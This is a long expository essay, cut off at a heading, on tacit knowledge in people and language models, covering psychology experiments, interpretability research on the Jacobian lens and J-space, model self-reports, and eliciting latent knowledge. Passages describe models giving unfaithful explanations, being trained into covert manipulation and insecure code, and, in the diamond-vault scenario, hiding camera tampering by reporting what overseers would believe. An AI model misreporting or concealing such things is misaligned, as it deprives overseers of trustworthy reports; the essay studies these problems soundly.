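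A simpler explanation is that people remember which letters tend to appear next to each other. If X never came directly before T in training, a person can reject a string containing XT without knowing any grammar. *Synthetic grammar learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) tested this with incorrect strings made entirely of permitted pairs in the wrong places. People were very poor at identifying these strings as incorrect, though slightly better than chance. In another experiment, the researchers asked people which pairs they recognised, and this conscious knowledge was enough to explain how well people do on the standard test.

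The method of questioning therefore matters. According to *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* (1992), researchers who believe in permanently unconscious knowledge typically ask people to describe what they know, while their critics use tests closer to recognition. In 1994 David Shanks and Mark St John set two conditions for a fair test. It must ask about the information people used, and be sensitive enough to detect everything they are aware of. Someone who relied on letter pairs will fail a question about grammar, so an experimenter who asks only about grammar will wrongly conclude that they learned rules unconsciously. Shanks and St John reviewed the experiments and concluded that none had satisfactorily established unconscious learning.

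Their critique narrows the gap between what people know and what they can say, but does not close it. Someone who recognises the pair TX when shown it may still be unable to name it unprompted. The experimenter also has to suspect that people use pairs before asking about them. An experimenter who only asks "How did you do that?" may learn almost nothing from a person who could have answered a more specific question.

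### Wrong reasons and missing steps

People may also give an unfaithful reason, meaning one that does not match the process behind their behaviour. The best-known evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another experiment, people who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" became about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained the choice with reasons such as their mothers using it.

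Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation pick a reason that seems plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than looking inside themselves for the cause. But the stockings study has the same weakness as the grammar experiments. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that the shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right and, finding no difference, settled on the last pair. If so, position influenced them only indirectly, through the order of inspection, and their denials may have been accurate. Even so, any shopper who said that the chosen pair was better made was wrong.

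Experts also make the more ordinary error of leaving things out when they describe a procedure. In a 2014 study, Maura Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps they had compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 51 per cent of the actions, 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge and 73 per cent of the decisions. The sample was tiny, and the list contained only five decisions.

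The interviews used cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for drawing out the decisions behind skilled work. *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring* explains that nobody can observe these decisions directly. When the surgeons described the operation without prompting, they gave 44 per cent of the steps, and the interviewer's prompts raised this to 66 per cent. Since the complete list came from surgeons, they could evidently state all of it between them. Most of what individual surgeons left out therefore seems to be what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which could be stated but goes unsaid for ordinary reasons.

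### Can putting something into words do damage?

Describing a face can make people worse at recognizing it, much as Polanyi's pianist plays worse when he thinks about his fingers. In a 1990 study, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. Later, 38 per cent of those who described the face picked the robber out of eight photographs, compared with 64 per cent of the others. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing.

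A group of laboratories repeated the experiment in two rounds in 2014. In the first, 31 laboratories asked people to describe the robber straight after the video and tested them about 20 minutes later. Describing him lowered the success rate by only 4 percentage points. In the second, 22 laboratories put the wait before the description, as in the 1990 experiment, and describing him lowered the success rate by 16 points. The effect is real, but smaller than it first appeared and sensitive to timing. Because the robber was in every set of photographs, the replication could not show whether describing him damaged people's memory or made them more reluctant to pick anyone.

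A later study of wine suggests that a person's vocabulary matters. Joseph Melcher and Schooler found in 1996 that describing a wine made untrained drinkers worse at recognising it, but did not harm trained experts' recognition. The untrained drinkers could taste more than they had words for, while the experts had learned a vocabulary along with the skill. This fits the idea that the harm comes from poor descriptions displacing good perceptions. It gives no reason to think that a face or a wine is indescribable, and a description that hurts the describer's own recognition might still be useful to someone else.

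### Language models that write down experts' rules

An outsider who wants to describe a skill must usually study many examples of it, which language models can now do quickly. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with maths tutoring. They used real conversations in which a child in the first five years of school had just made a mistake. Each came with the original tutor's reply and one that an expert teacher had written for comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4o read 320 of these conversations and listed eight steps that the experts appeared to follow. They included beginning by acknowledging the student's effort and asking questions that lead the student to the right answer.

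The rival explanation came from an earlier project, in which researchers interviewed four expert maths tutors and produced a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave different guidance to five groups, totalling 456 people who had never tutored maths. Each person replied to five student mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap is the expert teacher's average score minus the novice's.

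| Guidance given to novices | Gap between experts and novices |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| The experts' own three-step framework | 0.429 |
| Steps written by GPT-4o without seeing any conversations | 0.482 |
| Three steps written by GPT-4o from the conversations | 0.463 |
| Eight steps written by GPT-4o from the conversations | −0.088 |

The eight-step list reduced the gap by 0.517 points more than the experts' framework did, a statistically significant difference. Neither of the model's other lists beat the experts' framework, so the model needed both the conversations and the freedom to choose its own format.

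The title claims too much, however. Nearly all of the advantage was in caring, where the difference was 0.818 points, and the two groups did not differ reliably in usefulness. The experts' framework already included encouraging the student as one of about ten options, and the model turned it into a direct instruction. That made it better teaching material, but experts were hardly unable to say it. In a related test where GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tips from a college's tutor-training page, which had nothing to do with maths, produced overall scores about as high as the eight steps did. The eight steps scored higher on usefulness and the general tips scored higher on caring, so the novices gained most in caring, where general advice works at least as well.

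It also seems unlikely that the scores captured everything that makes someone an expert tutor. When eight experienced tutors rated 40 replies, their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with a correlation of about 0.71. But novices who had read a page of advice scored as high as expert teachers, and GPT-4o scored higher than the teachers when it used its own steps.

### What an observer can say that an expert cannot

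An experiment can show that a skill can be put into words by producing a description that works. It can hardly show that a skill cannot be, because after any failed attempt a better question, a larger set of examples or another observer might still succeed. Biederman would have been wrong if he had concluded, after twenty years of staring at the photographs, that no description existed.

Observers have some advantages over the expert. They can compare thousands of decisions, change one part of a picture at a time, and check the results against a biopsy or a dissected chick. But they may need the expert's help. Carlson circled the right place for Biederman and Shiffrar. He did not give them the rule about bulging and hollow beads, but without his circles they might never have found it.

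A description can also be useful without matching what the expert does. If beginners who use it score as well as experts, that is weak evidence that they share a method, because two different methods can be equally accurate. It is better evidence if they also make the same mistakes. After reading the sheet, beginners found the same photographs difficult as the professionals did, which suggests that the two groups were using much the same information. Cho and colleagues showed that their eight steps raised novices' scores, but they did not test whether expert tutors follow those steps.

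Even a faithful description may leave out a small part of the skill that matters a lot in practice. Most professional chick sexers took two or three months to reach 95 per cent accuracy, then up to six years to reach their best, largely because they had to learn rare types. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. On 1,000 chicks, a sexer with 99 per cent accuracy would earn $6.40, while one with 90 per cent would owe the hatchery $26. An album of rare types might shorten the training, as Biederman and Shiffrar suggest, but it would teach by example rather than by a rule.

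## Do language models know things they cannot report?

Researchers can check a language model's account of itself more directly than a surgeon's or a chick sexer's, because they can record the model's activations while it works and change them to see what happens. They have found that models sometimes rely on information missing from their explanations, but also sometimes correctly describe habits that nobody has told them they have.

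### What tacit knowledge means in a network

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) takes a definition of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Martin Davies. On his account, a system knows a rule explicitly if it stores the rule and looks it up, as a system with a text belief store would. It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to fit. An overseer learns little from conformity, since many rules can fit the same behaviour. For example, a network that sorts cats from dogs may fit both "pointed ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat". A system knows a rule tacitly if it stores no statement of the rule, but a single internal mechanism produces all the behaviour that the rule describes.

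Budding's example is a small network that completes sentences about tourist sights. It answers "Paris" to both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". The network might have memorised each sentence separately, or have one component that handles every sentence about the tower. Its answers alone do not show which, but an experimenter can find out by altering the component. If all the answers about the Eiffel Tower change together while those about the Brandenburg Gate stay the same, the network has tacit knowledge of where the tower is.

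Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. The system's inputs and outputs must mean something, inputs with the same meaning must produce their outputs through the same internal cause, and those inputs must share a property that triggers it. He thought neural networks would fail the last condition, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar representations are enough if they lead to the same processing.

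Budding's main evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited one layer of an early language model, GPT-J, to change where it placed the Eiffel Tower. The model's answers to reworded questions changed too, while its answers about other things mostly did not. She calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not change the answers to reworded questions, or changed the answers to unrelated ones. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits to other layers worked about as well, so the shared cause of the answers may not be where Meng's team located it.

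Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense can still be easy to report. GPT-J may have no stored sentence about the Eiffel Tower, but it will output the tower's location when asked. An obstacle to natural-language transparency arises only if the shared cause of a behaviour has no influence on the model's reports about that behaviour. To find such an obstacle, researchers must therefore trace the causes of both the behaviour and the reports.

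### A sum done one way and explained another

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model followed two routes at once. One estimated the sum, while the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the answer must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

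The explanation describes a correct method, but not the one the model used. This is probably because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many descriptions of carrying, while it had to get sums right by whatever method worked. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the case to people who invent explanations for their own behaviour, though they add that there is not yet enough evidence for the parallel. The method the model used can be described in a couple of sentences, so the model did not lack the words for it.

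*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), by Stephanie Fu and colleagues, describes a different gap, found in vision-language models. These models join an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into activations, to a language model that answers questions about the picture. When the researchers asked the whole system in words to do tasks such as judging depth or finding the point in one picture that matches a marked point in another, its accuracy fell close to chance. They got much better answers by reading the encoder's activations directly. The information was still present inside the language model, but the model used it poorly.

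The adding model uses information that it fails to describe. The vision-language model neither describes nor uses the information in its encoder, so the system as a whole probably does not know the answer. But an overseer would be wrong to conclude from its poor answers that the information was absent, and a later version with the same encoder might learn to use it.

### The Jacobian lens

In both studies, the researchers knew in advance what information they were looking for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead searched for the internal states that a model is ready to put into words, then tested what the model uses them for and what it can do without them. The team works at Anthropic, and most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

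A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes an activation for each token at every layer. After the last layer, a fixed grid of numbers, W, converts the activation into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model is likely to write next. Applying W directly to activations from earlier layers often gives nonsense because they use a different format, so the Jacobian lens first converts them to the last layer's format.

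To build the lens for a given layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activation h at position t would alter the final activation f at the same position or a later one, t′. The full table of these effects is called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number of f for a small change in one number of h. The researchers average these tables over many positions in a thousand varied texts:

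J = E[∂f(t′) / ∂h(t)], with t′ ≥ t

They can then read any activation from that layer with the formula

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

J h estimates what the activation would contribute, on average, to the model's final activations. The function norm rescales the result, W turns it into a score for each token, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The tokens with the highest scores form a short list of words that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later.

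The researchers average across texts because they want to find states that the model could talk about in general. Suppose one pattern in the activations raises the score for "spider" by 5 in one of 1,000 texts and has no effect in the rest, while another raises it by 0.5 in all of them. The averages are 0.005 and 0.5, so the lens links only the second pattern to the word.

The lens gives each token its own direction in activation space, called a J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding a few of these vectors in positive amounts. The researchers usually allow no more than 25. Without a limit, the J-space could include almost every activation, because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers.

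### What the J-space does

The J-space holds readable content mainly in the middle layers, from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once in these layers. Together they explain at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in the activations than the same number of random vectors would. Several vectors may stand for one idea, so they should not be counted as 25 separate thoughts. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at any one point.

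This small part of the activity strongly influences what the model reports. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. They then replaced the soccer vector with the rugby vector, and the model named rugby instead.

To test whether a rugby pattern elsewhere in the activations would have worked just as well, the researchers split the model's whole representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder. The effect of swapping the remainder vanished when the researchers prevented the new concept from entering the J-space at later layers.

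The model also uses the J-space for steps it never writes down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it must first identify the animal. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such puzzles, a swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers of Opus 4.5, a larger model.

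### Knowledge that works without the J-space

Other uses of knowledge do not depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages whose language was obvious but never named, and swapped the vector for that language with the vector for another. For a Spanish passage, for example, they replaced the "Spanish" vector with the "French" one.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
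|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

All these tasks require the model to register that the passage is Spanish. The swap changed what the model said about the language, but not its ability to write in Spanish or notice a sentence that did not belong.

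The separation is even clearer for line length. When a passage has lines of roughly equal width, the model breaks its own lines at about the right place, so it must somehow track how many characters it has written. When the model was just continuing such passages, the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. A swap that replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked only for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed the model's answer from F to S.

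Something similar happens with grammar. The model supplied an adjective when asked for the next word of a sentence, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When the researchers asked what part of speech should come next, "adjective" appeared in the lens and the model answered correctly.

In these cases the model states what it knows only when somebody asks, so the knowledge is much like what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. But the line-length experiment is a reason to treat the answers with caution. The swap made the model's report false without affecting the skill it described, so the report and the skill must have depended on different internal states at that stage of processing. An accurate answer about line length may therefore not come from the mechanism that places the line breaks.

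To find out what the J-space contributes overall, the researchers suppressed it by removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was already likely to write next, because they wanted to disrupt its internal processing and not its output.

The model still wrote fluently. Even in the heaviest version of the test, it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, picking the odd one out, and finding answers in a passage. Its score on two-step puzzles fell almost to zero. It also did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions. Its performance on school maths problems dropped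 much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in the text.

The boundary between the two groups is not entirely clear. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space. This is hard to reconcile with the trivia result, in which the model without the J-space could still choose the right answer from a list but was much worse at producing one unaided. A similar difference complicates experiments on people, who may recognise a pair of letters they could not have named.

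### Does the rest of the network hold unsayable knowledge?

A model may be able to talk about more than a tenth of what it knows. Variance measures how much the numbers in an activation vary, and a large variation may carry little knowledge. Many of the features outside the J-space deal with low-level grammar and bookkeeping. The line-length experiment also shows that information absent from the J-space can become available for report as soon as someone asks.

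The lens also misses much of what can be said, because it finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. "Prompt injection", the term for hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, shows up as two separate words that a reader must put together. Less familiar concepts may be spread over many tokens and hard to recognise in the list. People express most of what they know in phrases and sentences, so a concept that takes ten words to explain may have no J-lens vector even though it can be put into words. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to derive vectors for longer phrases. Other tools translate activations into whole sentences, but these sometimes contain invented content.

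Some of the researchers' own results show how hard it is to interpret a negative result. Swaps worked well for countries but poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that does not match the vectors for the number tokens, and either would produce the same poor result. The lens's output is also mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. The researchers do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read them.

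Even a good list of words from the lens does not show what the model believes, because it leaves out how the model connects them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to the thought that spiders have eight legs, or to a question about whether they do.

The experiments support the conclusion that, for concepts with a single-token name, the J-space is the main route from the model's internal states to its reports. Because the method is built from single words, it cannot determine whether the model also has concepts that it cannot put into words at any length.

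### A comparison with people

The title of the Gurnee study refers to global workspace theory, which the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop. According to the theory, specialised circuits do most of the brain's work without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many circuits can access, including the ones that produce speech. The theory predicts that people can report what is in the workspace and will struggle to report the rest.

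Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels between the J-space and the brain's workspace. The J-space's contents are reportable, limited in number and available for many different tasks, and the model does routine work without it. But they note that the brain's workspace keeps itself active through loops between regions, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. They also expect the brain to have cells that specialise in the workspace, while the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the network. They had doubted that information enters the J-space in the all-or-nothing way they observe in people. After an early draft of their commentary, the Anthropic team added analyses that partly met this objection. When the model received a blend of two country names, its early layers reflected the mixture and its later layers settled on one country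 or the other.

The parallel is useful even to someone with no view about machine consciousness, because it suggests which self-reports to trust. Dehaene and Naccache note that human introspection works mainly for slow, step-by-step reasoning. People can usually report the stages of a long calculation, but not how they recognised a face. Similarly, a model might accurately report that it went from 21 to 42 to 49, because those results passed through the J-space, but invent an account of how it got 21 from 4 and 17. This is a conjecture, since the evidence for the two halves of the claim comes from different models.

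Dehaene and Naccache also ask whether the J-space registers the model's confidence, its mistakes and the limits of its knowledge. One experiment hints that it might. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something while it copied a sentence, the forbidden concept usually appeared in the lens anyway, and "damn" appeared in 82 per cent of trials. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that the instruction alone may have prompted the word, whether or not the model had detected its failure.

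### Reports that turn out to be right

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models could describe tendencies they had picked up in training, although no one had trained them to report those tendencies. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues used the same tests to look for the mechanism behind this ability in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

Researchers trained one model to prefer a large, uncertain reward to a smaller guaranteed one, and another to write computer code with security flaws. They trained others to play a game in which the model had to get someone to say a target word, "ring" or "spring", without saying the word or revealing the aim. They then asked the models about themselves, for example "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The gambling model described its preference for risk correctly every time. In 85 per cent of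 its answers, the coding model described its code as insecure. The game-playing models identified their target word in 66 per cent of answers for "ring" and 56 per cent for "spring".

These results came from a very small change to each network. The researchers left the original weights alone and added a correction that could only shift one layer's output along a single direction. They then replaced the correction with a shift that was the same for every input and got about the same rates of accurate self-description.

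This helps to explain why the reports were accurate. The same correction made the model gamble and say that it liked risk, whereas in the addition case the behaviour and the report apparently had no shared cause. But a shared cause can produce an accurate report without the model examining itself. If training pushes a model towards everything associated with risk, it will choose risky options and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, even if it has no representation of its own habits.

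Other results count against a general ability to look inwards. The directions for gambling and for insecure code had almost nothing in common. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied a direction from one area to the other, the model described itself accurately only 10 to 22 per cent of the time. They suggest that models may take on "self-aware personas" for particular contexts and lack a unified awareness of themselves.

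Reports of exact quantities are harder to explain as mere association. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) trained models to give particular weights to different considerations when making choices. A model choosing between flats, for instance, might have to give natural light a certain amount more weight than quiet surroundings. The weights were random, so common sense about what buyers want would not reveal them. The models could still report, with some accuracy, the weights they had learned. Further training in explaining their choices made their reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over, at least in part, to decisions they had not learned through this kind of training.

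There is also evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data did, which suggests that its predictions did not come only from facts in that data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. The researchers left open how far this ability extends to more complex situations.

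Whether a model can report something therefore depends partly on its training, and a gap found in one model need not be permanent. But training a model to report accurately requires someone to know the right answer. Plunkett knew it because the experiment had put the weights into the model. For a process like the two-route addition, researchers must first discover the answer from outside the model, or hope that practice on known cases carries over to unknown ones.

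### Missing access or missing words?

The adding model lacked access to its method, although the words to describe it were available. The model that tracked line length had the words and could gain access when asked. In the vision-language models, the language component failed to use information that a short answer could have expressed. Better questions, training in self-report and external measurements are reasonable remedies for such problems, and none requires a new vocabulary.

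If the problem were instead a missing word, researchers would find an internal state that reliably shaped the model's behaviour, but neither they nor the model could say briefly what it represented. Budding allows for this possibility, noting that some causal structures in a network may have no description in everyday concepts but may still have one in a scientific or technical vocabulary.

The experiments on self-report are poorly suited to finding knowledge that no one has words for. To test whether a model reports that a line has 46 characters or that it prefers risk, a researcher must already be able to name the line length or the preference. The experiments therefore much more easily find knowledge that people can describe but the model cannot access when it reports on itself.

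## Could a capable model's concepts have no short English rendering?

The worry that a model's concepts will not fit into English may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that English has no single word for some concept the model uses. This is common and does little harm. For example, English has no everyday equivalent of the German *übermorgen*, so English speakers say "the day after tomorrow." A stronger claim is that no short phrase would do. A tax authority may need several pages to define who counts as a resident, but an accountant who has read them can apply the definition to new cases. The strongest claim is that no explanation of any length would let a person use the concept. If that were true of an important concept, no text belief store could convey it, however large.

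When the Jacobian lens finds no word for a pattern in a model's activations, this does not establish that the pattern cannot be described in English. A sentence might still describe it, and if nobody can find one, a text as long as a manual might.

### Facts that are easy to state and hard to check

Christiano has written about "inaccessible information", which *Introduction to inaccessible information* defines roughly as anything a model knows that an outsider cannot reliably learn. An outsider can check some facts directly. For others, they may be able to use a model that has proved reliable on similar facts, just as a good short-range weather forecaster might help to test a long-range one.

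Suppose a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today. Its real reason is that he refuses it every third day, and today is one of those days. Its trainers may find it more convincing that he refuses ice cream in cold weather. If they cannot tell which explanation is true, training will reward the model for giving the convincing one. Both explanations fit in one English sentence, and anyone could understand the true one, but it is inaccessible because nobody can check it.

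Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. For each possible plan, the system predicts what a camera in the vault will show, and it chooses plans whose predicted pictures look good to people. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera. The model must have information about the tampering to predict the picture correctly, but a person looking at the picture would see a diamond on its pedestal. Here too, the question "Is the diamond still there?" and its honest answer are plain English. But people can train the model to answer only on cases they can judge. Such training rewards a model for translating its information into English, and equally for working out what a person would believe after watching the video.

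An ontology mismatch makes the translation itself harder. A person's concept of where the diamond is might have a few possible values, such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The model might instead track what is at every point in space and have no variable for the diamond's location. A short rule could still translate between the two, though it would take a lot of computation. The translator would search all the points for the diamond, then look up which of the person's options that point falls under.

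Christiano and colleagues argue that the translation rule could become much longer. If people think in terms of solid objects and the model thinks in terms of atoms, a translator that counts the people in a room must go from atoms to molecules to objects to people. Each extra layer may lengthen the rule, and they see no obvious upper limit, although they grant that the physical world has only so many layers.

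They do not think a mismatch about physics is likely. They also imagine a model that predicts social change from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants or believes. They worry most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the model's internal structures are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of our concepts, and a person might not recognise them as concepts. They note that researchers looking inside a large language model find many unrecognisable computations, and they say some of these "may not have short explanations".

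An explanation can still be useful when it lacks a word for one of its concepts. In another example from *Introduction to inaccessible information*, Alice is ill because of exotic nanobots, which her doctors have no concept of. The model could leave the cause blank and still warn that ordinary diagnosis will fail. One reader commented that such examples feel like cheating, because they name what people are supposed to be unable to name. Anyone using English to illustrate the boldest claim faces the same difficulty.

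### Two predictions about alien concepts

Chris Olah expects models to become easier to read as they improve, and then harder, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote it after long exchanges with Olah but stressed that it was his own interpretation. On this conjecture, the simplest models are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. Even larger models can represent the proper concepts, so they are clearer. Olah had found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expects the trend to reverse around human-level performance, as models start using concepts that are just as crisp but alien to us.

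The comparison of two image networks slightly supports the rising part of the curve. Hubinger's account gives no evidence for the later fall, which is a guess about systems that did not exist in 2019. He suspected that the fall would come from relying on people to read the models unaided, and that readability might level off or keep rising if AI systems helped them.

Olah's alien concepts are a milder problem than the messy structures that Christiano and colleagues fear. His concepts are crisp, with definite boundaries, so people might learn them as they learn new scientific terms, whereas a messy structure might contain nothing definite enough to name.

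Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, is more pessimistic. In an essay first published in 2022 and since revised as MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he claims that "words only trace our real thoughts". He argues that because most human thinking never appears in words, a system could hardly become powerful just by imitating what people write, without an inner intelligence that figured out the people behind the text. He also claims that an AI system's thoughts are not built from our concepts. Even if researchers could work out what the numbers inside GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, represent, he expects they would find very little that translates into human thinking.

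The claim about words concerns people and is close to Polanyi's. It does not support the claim that AI systems think in alien concepts, and may count against it. If a model has to infer people's unspoken thoughts to predict their words, training would favor acquiring some of the concepts behind those thoughts. Yudkowsky offers no measurements of GPT-3's internals, and Anthropic's experiments with the Jacobian lens show that at least part of the processing in later models can be translated into words.

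### How long would the description be?

Whether a concept has a short description depends heavily on what the reader already knows, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model recognises an unnamed breed of dog from 300 cues, such as the set of the ears, and gives each cue its own weight. The reader knows a catalogue of 10,000 possible cues but has no concept of the breed. Each weight takes one of 16 values, and neither the choice of cues nor the weights follow any pattern. The unit of information is the bit, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The speaker must convey two things:

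- which 300 of the 10,000 cues matter: log₂ C(10,000, 300) ≈ 1,940 bits, where C(10,000, 300) is the number of ways to choose them
- how much each one counts: 300 × log₂ 16 = 1,200 bits

The total is about 3,140 bits. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries only 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, because readers can guess much of what comes next. At one bit per letter and 5.5 letters per word, counting the space, the description takes about 570 words. Across Shannon's full range, it takes about 440 to 950 words.

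Ordinary prose would take longer. A clause such as "pointed ears count moderately in favour" uses six words on one cue, so 300 such clauses would take 1,800 words. But the reader's background makes a far bigger difference.

| What the reader already has | Bits needed | Words of English |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 300 cues, only simpler ones from which to build them | 942,000 | 171,000 |
| All 10,000 cues, but no similar concept | 3,140 | 570 |
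| A similar concept that differs in 20 of its weights | 200 | 36 |
| The concept itself and a word for it | 16 | 1 |

If the reader already has a similar concept, the speaker can name it and then describe the differences. Picking the name from 50,000 words the reader knows takes about 16 bits, identifying the 20 cues that differ takes another 103, and giving their new weights takes 80. Barnes's phrase "looks quite like a wolf" saves words in this way. In the last case, one uncommon word carries all 16 bits.

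The first row shows how much an ontology mismatch could lengthen a description. If the reader knew none of the cues, and each took as long to describe as the breed did, the text would be as long as a couple of novels. If those descriptions also depended on unfamiliar cues, and shared no parts, it would grow to about 51 million words.

People rely on shared background all the time. Wentworth and Lorell point out in *Natural Latents* (2025) that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is too little information to build a concept from nothing, so the babies must have largely worked out what the word could refer to before they heard it.

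Whether a person can use a description depends on more than its length. Someone could read 570 words in a few minutes, but checking each cue for one second would take five minutes per photograph. A very long description may be more usable if it is well structured. Olah believes that researchers could in principle turn a neural network into code that people understand, although, by Hubinger's account, the result might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Programmers work on one part of the kernel at a time, without holding all of it in their heads.

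### Why different learners might share concepts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so very different minds that learn about the same world will tend to find them. If he is right, capable models will tend to arrive at the concepts people already have, and short English descriptions of those concepts will usually be available.

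Wentworth and David Lorell have worked out when one mind's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two things they can observe, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a hidden quantity of their own, called a latent. Alice's latent, Λ, is natural if it meets two conditions:

- P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
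- Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). You can work out Λ from either observation alone.

If X₁ and X₂ are the states of the molecules in two well-separated parts of a gas that has settled to an even temperature, then temperature is a natural latent, at least approximately. You can work out the temperature from either part alone, and once you know it, examining the molecules in one part gives you no more information about those in the other. Bob may never have heard of temperature, but whatever latent he uses to explain the link between the two parts must carry everything they have in common. That includes the temperature, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

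Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use a complete record of the first part of the gas as his latent, since it accounts for everything the first part shares with the second. He can recover Alice's latent from that record only if the first part alone determines it. Bob could also use a record of the second part, so the second part alone must determine Alice's latent. The results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

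The guarantee implies that if a human concept such as "diamond" is natural, any model that makes the same predictions contains enough information to recover it. It also implies that any natural concept in a model is a function of whatever concepts people use to explain the same observations.

But the theorem doesn't limit the length of a translation, so a function from Bob's latent to Alice's may exist and still take millions of words to write down. Wentworth and Lorell accept that many sets of observations have no natural latent. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the observations. A model that predicts something much better than people do violates this assumption, and such a model is the most likely to have concepts that people lack.

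### The Platonic representation hypothesis

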